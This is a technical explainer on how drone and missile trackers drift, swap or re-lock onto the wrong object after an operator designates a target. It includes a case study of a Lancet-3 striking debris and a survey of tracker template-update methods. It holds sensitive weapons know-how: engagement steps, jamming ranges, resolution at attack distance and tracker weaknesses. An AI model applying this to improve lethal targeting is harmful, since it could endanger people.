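# Track drift, track swap and re-acquisition onto the wrong object after an operator designates a target

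## From the operator's choice to impact

Many guided weapons steer themselves over the last part of their flight. An operator marks one object in a video image as the target (*designation*), and software then steers the weapon towards that object until impact (*terminal guidance*). The weapon can end up following something else, such as the next vehicle in a column or a patch of wall. If it hits that instead, the result is a *wrong-object strike*.

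Missiles with television and infrared cameras have worked on this principle for decades. The war in Ukraine has brought it to small, cheap aircraft, especially the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its own camera and crashes into the target. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the automated part of such an attack covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024 definitely used AI guidance. By August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of a New York Times investigation, locking on to a target chosen by an operator was the only use of machine vision that had reached large-scale use in the war.

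### One engagement, step by step

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), follows two Ukrainian systems through an attack. With the first, the VGI-9, the pilot manually flies the drone to the area and searches a live video feed with an enlarged picture in one corner. After visually confirming a target, the pilot switches on the lock-on function, which ends manual flight. With the second, a module from The Fourth Law, flipping a switch draws a red square around a truck and transfers control to the onboard computer.

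Several people may be involved in choosing a target before a pilot attacks it. The Cove's *Doctrine vs Reality*, on an Australian Army website, describes Ukrainian units in which a scout-drone operator finds a target and passes on its location, a duty officer authorises the attack, and a separate pilot carries it out. The pilot has to find the same object the scout saw, but in a different picture.

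The operator then marks a region of the image. Auterion's *Strike UI*, a manual for one maker's control software, describes two ways to do this. The operator can tap any point, and the software places a window of default size there. If a detection program has drawn labelled boxes around objects, the operator can instead tap inside a box, and where boxes overlap, the software selects the smallest one under the tap. A magnified inset shows the marked region, arrow controls shift it, and a status field changes from INACTIVE to TRACKING. The software starts from the pixels in that region and does not receive the operator's reason for choosing it, such as having just seen a soldier climb out of the left-hand truck.

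A *lock* is the state in which a tracker or seeker signals that it is following an object and can steer towards it. A seeker is the sensor in a weapon's nose that finds the target and measures its direction. The screen can still show a lock when the track is on the wrong object, because the signal reflects only the state of the tracker or seeker.

The *tracker* is the software that estimates where the marked object is in each new video frame. *Long-term Tracking in the Wild* (2018) defines the task as finding an arbitrary, user-chosen target in every frame, and notes that the user traditionally marks it with a rectangle in a single frame. The simplest method is template matching, which *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) describes as comparing a reference image of the object with each later frame. The tracker stores the contents of the rectangle as this reference image,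 or *template*. In the next frame it usually searches only near the last known position, since an object seldom moves far in a thirtieth of a second, and takes the best-matching patch as the new position. Many trackers also output a *confidence score*, the tracker's own estimate of how good the match is.

Flight software turns the target's position in the image into steering corrections. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target, another manages the flight, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The flight algorithm needs only a position to aim for, so if it receives the position of the wrong truck, it will steer towards that truck just as steadily.

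While this cycle runs, the radio link between drone and pilot may fail. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers, which drown out radio signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones* explains that a drone on its attack run also flies so low that ground and clutter break the line of sight, and that the video often turns patchy or cuts out just before impact. The pilot of a VGI-9 can still adjust the flight path slightly with the control stick while the link holds, but if it fails, the drone continues without the pilot's input.

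The operator's part can be short. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of one Ukrainian drone's video feed. The signal drops several times during the approach. At 56 seconds the screen shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of the target, and by 1:02 the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone flies the rest of the way without further input.

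Some drones that appear to home on a target have no lock, and so no track to lose. An autopilot can hold the last course after the signal drops, which may be enough to hit a parked tank. The War Zone looked at two early Ukrainian videos and could not tell whether the drones were doing more than holding course.

### What the camera sees on the way in

A small calculation shows how little the tracker has to work with at first. Take a camera whose picture is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees. Its focal length, expressed in pixels, is half the picture's width divided by the tangent of half the angle:

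320 / tan 45° = 320 pixels

An object's width in the picture is this focal length times its real width, divided by its distance. For a vehicle 5 metres long, side-on to the camera, that gives:

| Distance | Width of the vehicle in the picture | Width of the scene that one pixel covers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 3 pixels | 1.6 m |
| 250 m | 6 pixels | 0.8 m |
| 100 m | 16 pixels | 0.3 m |
| 25 m | 64 pixels | 0.08 m |

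At 500 metres a van and an armoured car both look like smudges about three pixels wide. If two such vehicles stand in line with a three-metre gap, their centres are five pixels apart, so a tap that is off by that much designates the wrong one. A camera with a narrower field of view puts more pixels on the vehicle, but enlarging the picture on the screen does not. The feed that The Fourth Law showed to CSIS was low-resolution analog video.

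A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 19 seconds to close from 500 metres to 25. At thirty frames a second, that is 570 matches in a row, each starting from the result of the one before. By the end, the vehicle appears twenty times wider, with wheels, windows and a turret that were not visible at the start. The original template no longer fits, so the tracker has to rescale or renew it in flight, and a renewal can take in pixels that belong to something else.

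The vehicle is also only five to eight pixels wide at 200 to 300 metres, the edge of the jamming that CSIS describes. A pilot with this camera who loses the picture there loses it before the target becomes recognisable.

### Drift, swap, loss and re-acquisition

*Track drift* is the gradual movement of a track off its target. The best match in one frame is slightly off the target, the next search starts from there, and some seconds later the track is on the background or an adjoining object. The template often includes some background from the beginning, because a rectangle seldom fits an object exactly. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) reports that its tracker failed on a stick insect that looked much like the background and filled less than half of its box. It also lists low target resolution as a cause of failure, as in the first row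 of the table.

*Track swap* is a jump of the track from the designated object to another one. The usual cause is a *distractor*, an object in view that resembles the target closely enough to attract the tracker. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025) call distractors a key challenge for the field in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*. Drift and swap are not always distinct. In one test video in *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (2026), several similar penguins appear together, and strong existing trackers gradually move from one to another. A high confidence score is poor protection against a swap because it measures resemblance to the target, and a distractor also resembles the target.

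A *loss* happens when the target is no longer in the area that the tracker searches. The cause may be an abrupt movement or *occlusion*, in which an obstacle, smoke or dust hides the target wholly or partly. *Tracking for Half an Hour* (2017) uses the name "sampling drift" for a target that has left the search area, although the tracker need not have slid off the target.

What happens when a tracker loses its target depends on the tracker's design. *Performance Evaluation Methodology for Long-Term Visual Object Tracking* (2019) places trackers on a spectrum. The simplest have no explicit way to detect an occlusion or find the target again, so they keep picking the best match in view. Intermediate trackers report a position only while an internal measure indicates that the target is visible. Trackers at the far end detect the failure and then search for the target.

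*Re-acquisition*, which the tracking literature calls re-detection, is finding and locking onto a target again after losing track of it. Because the tracker searches by appearance, it may lock onto a second truck of the same model instead. It may also recover the right target by chance. *Exploring 3 R's of Long-term Tracking* (2019) examines trackers that follow another object until it happens to meet the target, and trackers that stay frozen on the background until the target passes through. Most scoring methods give credit for such recoveries. A weapon seldom has time for them, because a drone 100 metres from the wrong truck, flying at 25 metres a second, hits it in four seconds.

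In semi-active laser guidance, a separate designator shines a laser on the target and the weapon homes on the reflected light. The weapon has no template, so the corresponding failure is the laser spot falling on something other than the target.

### Errors that look the same from outside

A weapon can hit the wrong place even if the track never moved. In a miss, the track stays on the right object but the weapon fails to reach it. CSIS notes that current systems work within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank, though perhaps not at its weakest point. In a misidentification, the error comes before designation. For example, the pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one and marks it, and the tracker stays on that van until impact.

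When a weapon selects its own target, there is no operator-designated object for its track to leave. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Meduza reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals in the drones, but did find cameras, small Nvidia computers and code that showed which kinds of target the system had learned to recognise. The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and that the drone then picks the final target, for example a propane tank, by itself. If they are right, nobody designated a particular tank.

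The main distinction in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, is between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it may use terminal guidance to reach them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* interprets the distinction as depending on who judges the target, which leaves it unclear whether a track swap counts as a selection by the machine. The directive's broader term, "unintended engagement", covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This includes both a wrong-object strike and a strike on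 the misidentified van.

### Lock before launch and lock after launch

With *lock before launch*, the seeker locks on while the weapon is still on its launcher, so the operator can check whether it has locked onto the intended target and decline to fire if it has not. With *lock after launch*, the seeker locks on in flight, so an aircraft can carry the missile inside its body, where the seeker has no view out.

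An FPV drone with terminal guidance locks on after launch, but its pilot is normally watching through its camera at that moment. With some missiles, no one is watching. The missile flies to where the target is expected to be, its seeker switches on, and it locks onto something inside its *acquisition basket*, the area the seeker can see when it starts to search. The Department of Defense also classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that they rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the basket contains only what the operator selected. The operator is then relying on a forecast of what will be in that area when the seeker switches on. A tracker that searches again after losing its target also has a basket, but the basket's position depends on where the drone happens to be pointing, and no one planned what would be in it.

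Three questions therefore apply to every case, whether the weapon is a drone, a missile or a laser-guided bomb. Which object did the operator choose? Which object does the track hold now? Who could notice a difference in time to act on it?

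## The Lancet video of January 2024: a lock that left a vehicle for debris

The best-known public report of a drone leaving its target concerns the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition that can circle over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage, published in late January 2024, in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but diverted at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

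In a typical Lancet attack, a scout drone finds the target and the crew then sends the Lancet to that location, where an operator watches the approach through its nose camera. ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the weapon. Early versions were much less likely to hit a target that left its original location, according to Oryx (2022), a project that catalogues equipment losses from photographs and video. A lock that follows the target would remove much of that problem, so ZALA had good reason to add one.

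### What the screen showed

The lock display first attracted wide notice in October 2023. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a video of an 18 October attack on an RM-70 rocket launcher, about nine kilometres from the front near Toretsk. The operator kept the launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then appeared around it with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stayed on the launcher until impact. Many Lancet videos from the following months showed a box that moved with the target and a notice that Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* gives as "target locked". Both messages may translate the same Russian phrase.

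Reports interpreted this display very differently. EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* relayed claims from Russian Telegram channels that the drone had found and struck a self-propelled gun without human intervention. The visible evidence was a thin green box. Defence Blog, drawing on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, took the same kind of box as a sign of image processing that helps an operator, who still has to provide input.

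The same box could appear on the screen in at least three cases: the software only highlights the object while the operator steers, it provides terminal guidance towards an object the operator has marked, or it recognises and chooses the object by itself. Breaking Defense noted that video alone cannot show whether the software was highlighting the target or guiding the drone. The Institute for Science and International Security found that the Lancet-3 carries a Jetson module, a small Nvidia computer that enables it to seek and track objects. The drone therefore probably could have steered itself, but this does not establish that it did so on a given flight.

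The debris video is slightly better evidence that software was steering than the videos of successful hits are. Either a skilled pilot or a working tracker can keep the crosshair on the target, so a clean hit could be the work of either. A pilot with an armoured vehicle in the middle of the picture has little reason to turn away from it and into rubble. The pilot could still have made a mistake or lost the video feed.

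The Institute for the Study of War writes that the drone diverted, while SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024), on a special-operations news site, describes the turn as a shift of the drone's lock from a vehicle to a pile of debris. The difference matters because if the box moved to the debris and the aircraft followed, the track had left the target. If the box stayed on the vehicle while the aircraft turned, the tracker was right and something else went wrong. The two accounts are also not independent, since the Institute cites a Forbes article alongside the video and SOFX lists Forbes as further coverage. Neither gives the vehicle's model, the location of the attack or how long the lock had lasted.

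### The box disappears

David Hambling, a freelance journalist, wrote the Forbes article, which appeared on 14 February 2024. He had compared Lancet videos over time and noticed that those from "the last two weeks or so" seemed to have neither the "target locked" notice nor the box. He concluded that the maker had released automated target recognition software prematurely and then recalled it.

The timing fits, since two weeks before 14 February is the end of January, when the debris video had just come out. But the missing box is weak evidence that the function was gone. ZALA or the units that release the footage could have removed the overlay from the recordings, and they had a motive, since foreign analysts had been studying it since October. Operators could also have stopped using the lock for a while, without any recall. Two weeks of released clips is also a short sample.

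Breaking Defense asked three specialists about the analysis. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said it "looks about right to me". Sam Bendett of CNA, a US think tank that works closely with the Pentagon, thought it was accurate, but had also spoken to Hambling for the original article, so this was not a fully independent check. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) agreed that the interpretation was probable. A few weeks earlier, Pettyjohn's CNAS report *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) had called the Lancet-3's advertised autonomy unverified. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" about its weapons.

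Kott had seen no independent confirmation and did not think "one can even exist", a caveat that applies to the whole episode. Breaking Defense similarly wrote that confirming the analysis would take Russian military documents or the drone's software code. The three specialists were judging the recall, and none of them discusses the debris strike in the article. Their agreement makes it more likely that the lock had problems in general, but it is little evidence of what happened in that one attack.

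### The lock after February 2024

SOFX reported that by 1 March 2024, Lancet displays were showing the names of vehicles, such as the 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun and the Leopard 2 tank, where they had earlier shown only a lock notice. If Hambling was right about a recall, ZALA may have released a revised version within about a month.

Recognising a vehicle's type is a separate task from tracking the vehicle, but it could help with this fault. Recognition software should find no vehicle in a heap of debris, and the drone could then drop the lock. It is not known whether ZALA linked recognition to tracking in this way. Recognition would not stop a track from swapping between two vehicles of the same type.

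In March 2025 Euromaidan Press summarised another Forbes article by Hambling, which said that the problems with the Lancet's lock "now seem to have been solved" and that crews used the function in about a third of attacks. This is the most direct public statement that the fault is gone, and it comes from the same analyst who inferred the recall. The summary does not explain how Hambling arrived at a third. If the figure comes from a count of released videos, it is the share of released attacks in which a lock was visible, and does not show how often the lock held or why crews did not use it in the rest.

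Later claims come mostly from the maker and the Russian state, and they do not agree on how much the drone does by itself:

- Novichkov (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, reported that ZALA had shown an export version at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi that could recognise military and civilian targets.
- In August 2025 the Russian news site www1.ru (2025) relayed a ZALA statement that targeting was now fully automatic. The operator points to an object and the Lancet holds it, even if it is moving fast.
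- ZALA's own website, in an undated item, describes the guidance as semiautomatic, with automatic corrections for weather and target movement.
- In April 2026, according to Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, a representative of Russia's arms export agency said that upgrades had improved the export model's precision.
- In May 2026 www1.ru's *“Lancet” with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) reported that the Lancet's guidance system, called IRRA, finds, identifies and attacks targets without an operator in the final stretch of the flight.

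Ukrainian military intelligence gave a more modest account in March 2026. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), it found that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting with Jetson-based modules. The two accounts can both be partly true, since an operator may guide the drone for most of the flight and leave the last seconds to software. Still, more than two years after the debris video, outsiders could not say with confidence whether an operator or software steers a Lancet at the end of its flight.

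### Why the drone might have turned

Drift, a distractor, a faulty re-acquisition and an action by the operator could each have put the drone into the debris. So could an ordinary miss, in which the track stayed on the vehicle. They would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What the video should show | What recorded data would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The box creeps off the vehicle over many frames, with part of the vehicle still inside it for a time | Stored templates that contain more and more debris |
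| Distractor | The box jumps to the debris within a frame or two while the vehicle is still in view | Nearly equal match scores for vehicle and debris just before the jump |
| Re-acquisition after loss | The box or the lock notice disappears, then returns on the debris | A gap in the track, followed by a new lock |
| Operator action | The box disappears or moves with no matching change in the scene | A cancelled lock, a new designation or stick movements |
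| Miss with the track intact | The box stays on the vehicle while the aircraft turns away | Steering commands that still point at the vehicle |

The Institute's phrase "at the last minute" is weaker evidence of a sudden jump to a distractor than it seems, because a slow slide close to the target can also look like a sudden swerve. If the track slides three metres sideways, from the vehicle to rubble beside it, a drone 100 metres away has to turn by about 2 degrees to follow, which a viewer would hardly notice. From 10 metres away, the same shift takes about 17 degrees. The vehicle's image also grows fastest at the end, when an updated template is most likely to take in background.

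Debris is also a poor distractor. A heap of rubble could look like a vehicle from far away, when both appear small and coarse, but much less so near the end of the dive, when the vehicle fills a good part of the frame.

A loss of lock followed by re-acquisition onto the debris is harder to rule out. Neither published account mentions a break in the lock, but the clip may be missing frames. If it was recorded from the operator's radio feed, a dropout would have removed frames that the tracker on board still received. An editor could also have cut the clip. Smoke or dust from an earlier strike might have briefly hidden the vehicle and left the debris as the best match in view.

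The operator may also have intervened. The pilot could have decided that the vehicle was already a wreck, or a decoy, cancelled the lock and then had too little time to reach anything else, in which case the strike would not be a tracking failure. The pilot could also have accidentally nudged the marked region onto the rubble.

If SOFX is right that the lock itself moved, the most likely explanation is that it drifted onto rubble next to the vehicle, because that doesn't require the rubble to have looked like armour or the track to have been interrupted without anyone reporting it. A bad re-acquisition is almost as likely. If SOFX was only paraphrasing a report that the drone changed course, an ordinary miss and operator action become about as plausible. A frame-by-frame study of the original file could distinguish between most of these explanations, provided that the tracking box is visible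 throughout. The drone's own log would be better evidence, but if it kept one, the log was on board when the drone hit the debris.

The operator could not have done much either. At the 25 metres a second assumed in the earlier example, a drone 10 metres from impact has 0.4 seconds left, so the operator might see the box leave the vehicle and still be unable to correct it.

### Strike videos as evidence

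The public knows about this failure only because someone released the footage. The Institute for the Study of War cites a YouTube video and a post on milinfolive, a Russian military page on the social network VK. Footage of most failures is probably never released. The www1.ru article from May 2026 describes a compilation of 13 destroyed targets, including a tank, two radar stations and a minivan. It does not give how many attacks the crews chose these from, so it provides no hit rate.

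Editors can also remove the evidence of failure from a clip they do release. Josh Brooks, a former US Marine who writes for the combat-footage site Funker530, observed that the scout drone's video in many Lancet clips stops before a viewer can judge the damage. He takes this as a usual sign that the strike failed, because clips of clear successes run a few seconds longer. An apparent hit may also mislead. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, in which a Ukrainian officer describes seeing the same gun "destroyed" several times online while it was still in service. Russian outlets shared footage from two cameras showing a Lancet hitting what they took for a Su-25 attack jet at an airbase near Kryvyi Rih. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* reported that the aircraft was a decoy.

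Oryx tried to list both hits and misses by Lancets and similar munitions. It later stopped recording misses and last updated the list in March 2023, seven months before the lock display drew attention.

The effect of selective release on an error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 released videos show a lock and that in one of them the drone leaves its target. Let *r* be how many times likelier a successful attack is to be released than a failed one. The true share of failures is then:

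*r* / (*r* + 199)

If successes and failures are equally likely to be published, the share is 0.5%. If successes are 25 times likelier to be published, it is 11%, and if they are 100 times likelier, it is 33%. Nobody outside the Russian units and ZALA knows this ratio, *r*, so the debris video shows that such a failure can happen but gives almost no information about how often it happens.

Swaps between two real targets are even harder to detect. If a track jumps from one truck to another and the drone destroys the second, the video still shows a destroyed truck, and the crew can release it as a success. To notice the swap, a viewer would have to know which truck the operator designated, and the clip may begin after the jump. The Lancet case became known partly because the drone hit debris, which no one would choose as a target.

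Wreckage can answer some questions that video cannot. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that another Russian drone, the V2U, is probably fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian analysts found no components that would let an operator control it. This method does not work for the Lancet, which has a radio link. If an examiner finds both a link and a Jetson module, either a person or software could have steered the drone, and the examiner needs the flight's data to learn which did.

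## Template drift: the 2004 template update experiment and its successors

If the Lancet's lock did slide onto rubble, template updating could explain it. A tracker has to update its template as the vehicle's appearance changes, but it takes each new image from its current track position, so any tracking error becomes part of the template.

Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker studied this dilemma experimentally in *The Template Update Problem* (2004), having first presented the experiment at a conference in 2003. Template tracking dated back to 1981, but they noted that how to update the template had received very little attention.

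### Three update rules and one car

T₁ is the template from the first frame, and Tₙ is the template in use at frame n. The tracker looks for the position pₙ that minimizes the sum of squared brightness differences between Tₙ and frame n over all the template's pixels. The position includes rotation and size as well as location. Iₙ(pₙ) is the patch of frame n at that position.

The simplest rule is never to update:

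Tₙ₊₁ = T₁

This template stays clean, but sooner or later the object no longer looks like it. The opposite rule is to copy the latest match:

Tₙ₊₁ = Iₙ(pₙ)

This template is always up to date, but pₙ is always slightly off, and each copy carries the shift forward. How fast the shift grows depends on the direction of the errors. Over the 570 frames of the attack run worked out earlier, an error of a tenth of a pixel per frame adds up to about 2 pixels if the directions are random and 57 pixels if they are all the same.

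Matthews and colleagues proposed copying the match only after correcting it. Starting from pₙ, the tracker searches a second time, now with the original template T₁, and gets a corrected position qₙ. Then:

if |qₙ − pₙ| ≤ ε, then Tₙ₊₁ = Iₙ(qₙ); otherwise Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ

If the two positions differ by more than a small threshold ε, something has gone wrong, and the tracker keeps its current template.

The 2004 experiment tested the three template update rules on a 972-frame video of a car. With the copied template, the track had drifted off the car by around frame 200. With the template that never changed, tracking failed after frame 312. With re-alignment, the tracker followed the car to the end and renewed the template in every frame.

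One video of one car is limited evidence, although the three researchers describe the result as typical. They also ran a larger test on the same footage, in which they shifted the starting position at random 50 times for each of the 972 frames and counted how often the tracker returned to the car. Re-alignment did far better than the fixed template. They left the copying rule out of the graph because its template drifted within a few frames and none of its trials reached the right place. Many of those trials still converged on a good match in the wrong place.

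A second test used a 947-frame video of a driver's face and a more elaborate template that could model changes in shape and lighting. Again, every version that updated its model and then re-aligned it beat the version without updates.

Under the re-alignment rule, the first template always determines the final position, and the newest template only brings the search close enough to avoid settling on a false match nearby. If the search were perfect, the result would be the same as never updating the template. *A Diffusion Process on Riemannian Manifold for Visual Tracking*, a 2013 paper, points out that the target may therefore change only in ways that a warped version of the first picture can reproduce. When a car turns to show a side that was hidden in the first frame, warping the first picture cannot produce that side. The positions found with the two templates then disagree, and the tracker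 stops renewing the template, which becomes outdated.

### The running average

Many later trackers adopted a simpler compromise between keeping and copying. They blend a little of each new match into the old template:

T_new = (1 − r) T_old + r x

Here x is the latest match and r is the update rate, fixed between 0 and 1. The tracker never updates the template at r = 0 and replaces it with the latest match at r = 1.

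Suppose that a lorry stops in front of the designated vehicle and the track stays where it is, so that every new x shows the lorry. After n frames, the old template keeps a weight of (1 − r)ⁿ. A common rate is 0.02, which Henriques, Caseiro and colleagues (2014), in *High-Speed Tracking with Kernelized Correlation Filters*, used in the best version of a widely copied tracker known as KCF. After 50 frames:

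0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in 50 frames, less than 2 seconds at thirty frames a second, the original falls to about 36% of the weight and the lorry makes up the other 64%. Other published rates give very different results:

| Update rate r | Weight left to the original after 50 frames | Frames until the lorry outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.02 | 36% | 35 |
| 0.075 | 2% | 9 |
| 0.125 | 0.1% | 6 |

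A low update rate protects the template during an occlusion but makes it outdated when the target changes quickly, so no single rate suits both cases.

The confidence score gives little protection, because it measures agreement with the current template, which is built from whatever the tracker has recently been following. Suppose, as a simplification, that the pictures of the vehicle and the lorry have nothing in common, and that the score runs from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match. With r = 0.02, the lorry scores 0 when it first appears, 0.72 after 35 frames, 0.87 after 50 and 0.99 after 100. The real vehicle's score falls from 1 to 0.50 after 50 frames. If the vehicle came back into view beside the lorry at that point, the tracker would stay on the lorry.

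In this example the score drops at the start, and a tracker could use that drop as a warning. When something covers the target slowly, the score may not drop clearly, because each frame looks much like the one before. *Visual Tracking with Similarity Matching Ratio* (2012) reports this failure in a tracker that copied a new template from every frame. On the benchmark videos its small errors did not add up to visible drift, but during a very slow occlusion the covering object's pixels spread through the template until they dominated it, and the tracker failed.

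### Correlation filters that stop updating

The first widely used remedy was to stop learning when the match looks doubtful. Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues built this into the MOSSE tracker in *Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (2010). A correlation filter is a small pattern that the software slides over the search area to produce a map of responses. The software computes the filter so that the map should have one sharp peak on the target and be nearly flat elsewhere. MOSSE updates the filter by a running average with a rate of r = 0.125, the fastest in the table.

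The warning comes from the shape of the map. The peak-to-sidelobe ratio is the height of the peak above the average of the surrounding map, divided by the standard deviation of that surrounding map:

PSR = (peak − mean of surroundings) / standard deviation of surroundings

Bolme and colleagues saw ratios between 20 and 60 in normal tracking. A drop to about 7 indicated that the target was hidden or that tracking had failed. The tracker could then stop updating and pick up the target again if it reappeared looking much the same. A plain averaged template scored between 3 and 10 even in good conditions, so its ratio could not be used to detect these problems.

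They tested the filters on seven videos of vehicles, toys and faces, and labelled the output by hand as good, off centre or lost. Three types of correlation filter tracked the target perfectly in four of the videos. In another, a man turned his head, and the filters followed a point that had been at the centre of his face until it reached the edge of his head, where half the tracking window showed background. The filters adapted to that window, and when he turned back, some stayed off centre and some lost the face.

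In all seven videos the drift came with a low ratio, so the shape of the peak is a better warning than the height of the match. But the warning is strongest while the target is changing, because once a filter has adapted to its new window, it can produce a clean peak there again. Bolme and colleagues suggested occasionally recentring the filter on the first frame, which is close to the 2004 rule.

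KCF, the tracker with the 0.02 rate, lacked this safeguard. Henriques and colleagues kept it deliberately simple, without failure detection, and trained it on every new position. It still placed the target's centre within 20 pixels of its true position in 73% of frames across 50 videos, against 43% for MOSSE. They attributed most of the gain to better image features and to learning from thousands of examples of the background. Average scores can therefore rise a great deal while a known cause of drift remains. *Correlation Tracking via Robust Region Proposals* (2018) shows KCF drifting off its target in a video of joggers because it keeps updating while another person produces almost as strong a response.

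Several trackers of that period restored the safeguard. *High Speed Tracking With A Fourier Domain Kernelized Correlation Filter* (2018) updates its filter only when the peak-to-sidelobe ratio exceeds a threshold. *State-aware Anti-drift Robust Correlation Tracking* (2018) requires both a high peak and a well-shaped response map before updating.

Another approach was to give the first frame more weight, since it is the only one that certainly shows the target. *Region-filtering Correlation Tracking* (2018) does this by letting the weights add up to slightly more than 1. With the paper's values, the first frame's share after 50 updates rises from 36% to only about 43%, and it still shrinks with every frame. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Correlation Filters with Long-Term and Short-Term Memory for Object Tracking*, instead argued for a separate long-term memory of the target's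 appearance, without which a drifting filter has nothing to return to.

### Matching networks and learned updates

From 2016 onwards, many researchers turned to Siamese networks, which are trained in advance on large video collections to judge whether two image patches show the same object. One branch of the network processes the template, the other processes the search area, and the tracker picks the location where the two match best. The original version followed the "never update" rule, keeping the first frame's template for the whole video. But because it compares learned features instead of raw brightness, it tolerates much more change in the target's appearance before the template no longer matches.

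Later versions added the running average, which did not always help. In *Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers*, Zhang, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019) tested update rates from 0 to 0.2 on the 60 videos of a 2018 tracking competition. An older network did best with a rate between 0.01 and 0.05. DaSiamRPN, a stronger network, did best when it kept its original template without updating it, and its score fell quickly as the rate rose.

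Zhang and colleagues identified three problems with the average. The update rate is the same in every situation. It is also the same across the whole template, so a tracker cannot update the visible half of a vehicle without also updating the hidden half. A tracker that has drifted cannot recover, partly because it no longer has the first template. They replaced the formula with a small network, UpdateNet, which takes the first template, the accumulated template and the latest match, and predicts the best template for the next frame.

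The UpdateNet paper compares several designs using the competition's main score, which combines how closely the tracker's box fits the target with how often the tracker fails. The older network, which updated its template with a running average, scored 0.188. UpdateNet scored between 0.205 and 0.214 when it built the new template freely or from recent ones, and 0.250 when it had to express the new template as a correction to the first. Further training raised that to 0.262. The largest gain therefore came from tying each update to the first template, the only one certain to be correct.

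*BackTrack* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) added a test that each new template must pass before the tracker accepts it. The software tracks the candidate backwards through the frames already seen. A candidate that really shows the target should lead back along the target's earlier path, while a patch of background or a passing vehicle will probably lead elsewhere. The tracker scores how well the candidate fits that path and rejects it if the score is poor, even if the latest match looks good.

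### Memory-based trackers

Most leading trackers now store several past frames instead of a single blended template. SAM 2, a general video model from Meta that many of them build on, works as follows, according to Videnović and colleagues:

- The memory always holds the first frame, with the outline that the user supplied.
- It also holds the six most recent frames, with outlines that the tracker drew itself.
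- For each new frame, the network compares every part of the picture with all the stored frames and proposes three possible outlines of the target.
- It predicts how well each outline overlaps the true target, picks the one with the highest prediction and stores it. The oldest of the six recent frames drops out.

This design keeps the first frame from fading, as it would in a running average. But SAM 2 replaces all six of the other stored frames within six frames, or a fifth of a second at thirty frames a second. If the tracker outlines the wrong thing for that long, every stored outline except the first is wrong. SAM 2 also stores frames in which it found no target, so a brief occlusion can fill those six places with empty outlines.

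Alansari, Naseer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking*, traced SAM 2's drift to its storing every frame regardless of reliability. Its successor, SAM 3, keeps only frames in which the target is confidently present. In their comparison on LaSOT, a set of long videos, the large version of SAM 2 scored 68.5 out of 100 for how closely the tracker's box overlaps the true one, and SAM 3 scored 74.7. SAM 3 also has a stronger image network, so the gain cannot be credited entirely to its more selective memory.

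The memory's effect is clearer in a separate comparison, in which the same researchers gave SAM 3 the distractor-aware memory of Videnović and colleagues without changing the network. This memory also keeps frames that help to tell the target from look-alikes. SAM 3's score rose from 74.7 to 76.5 on LaSOT but fell from 84.5 to 84.0 on another benchmark, GOT-10k. The researchers concluded that filtering by confidence is not enough under long occlusion, complex motion and clutter.

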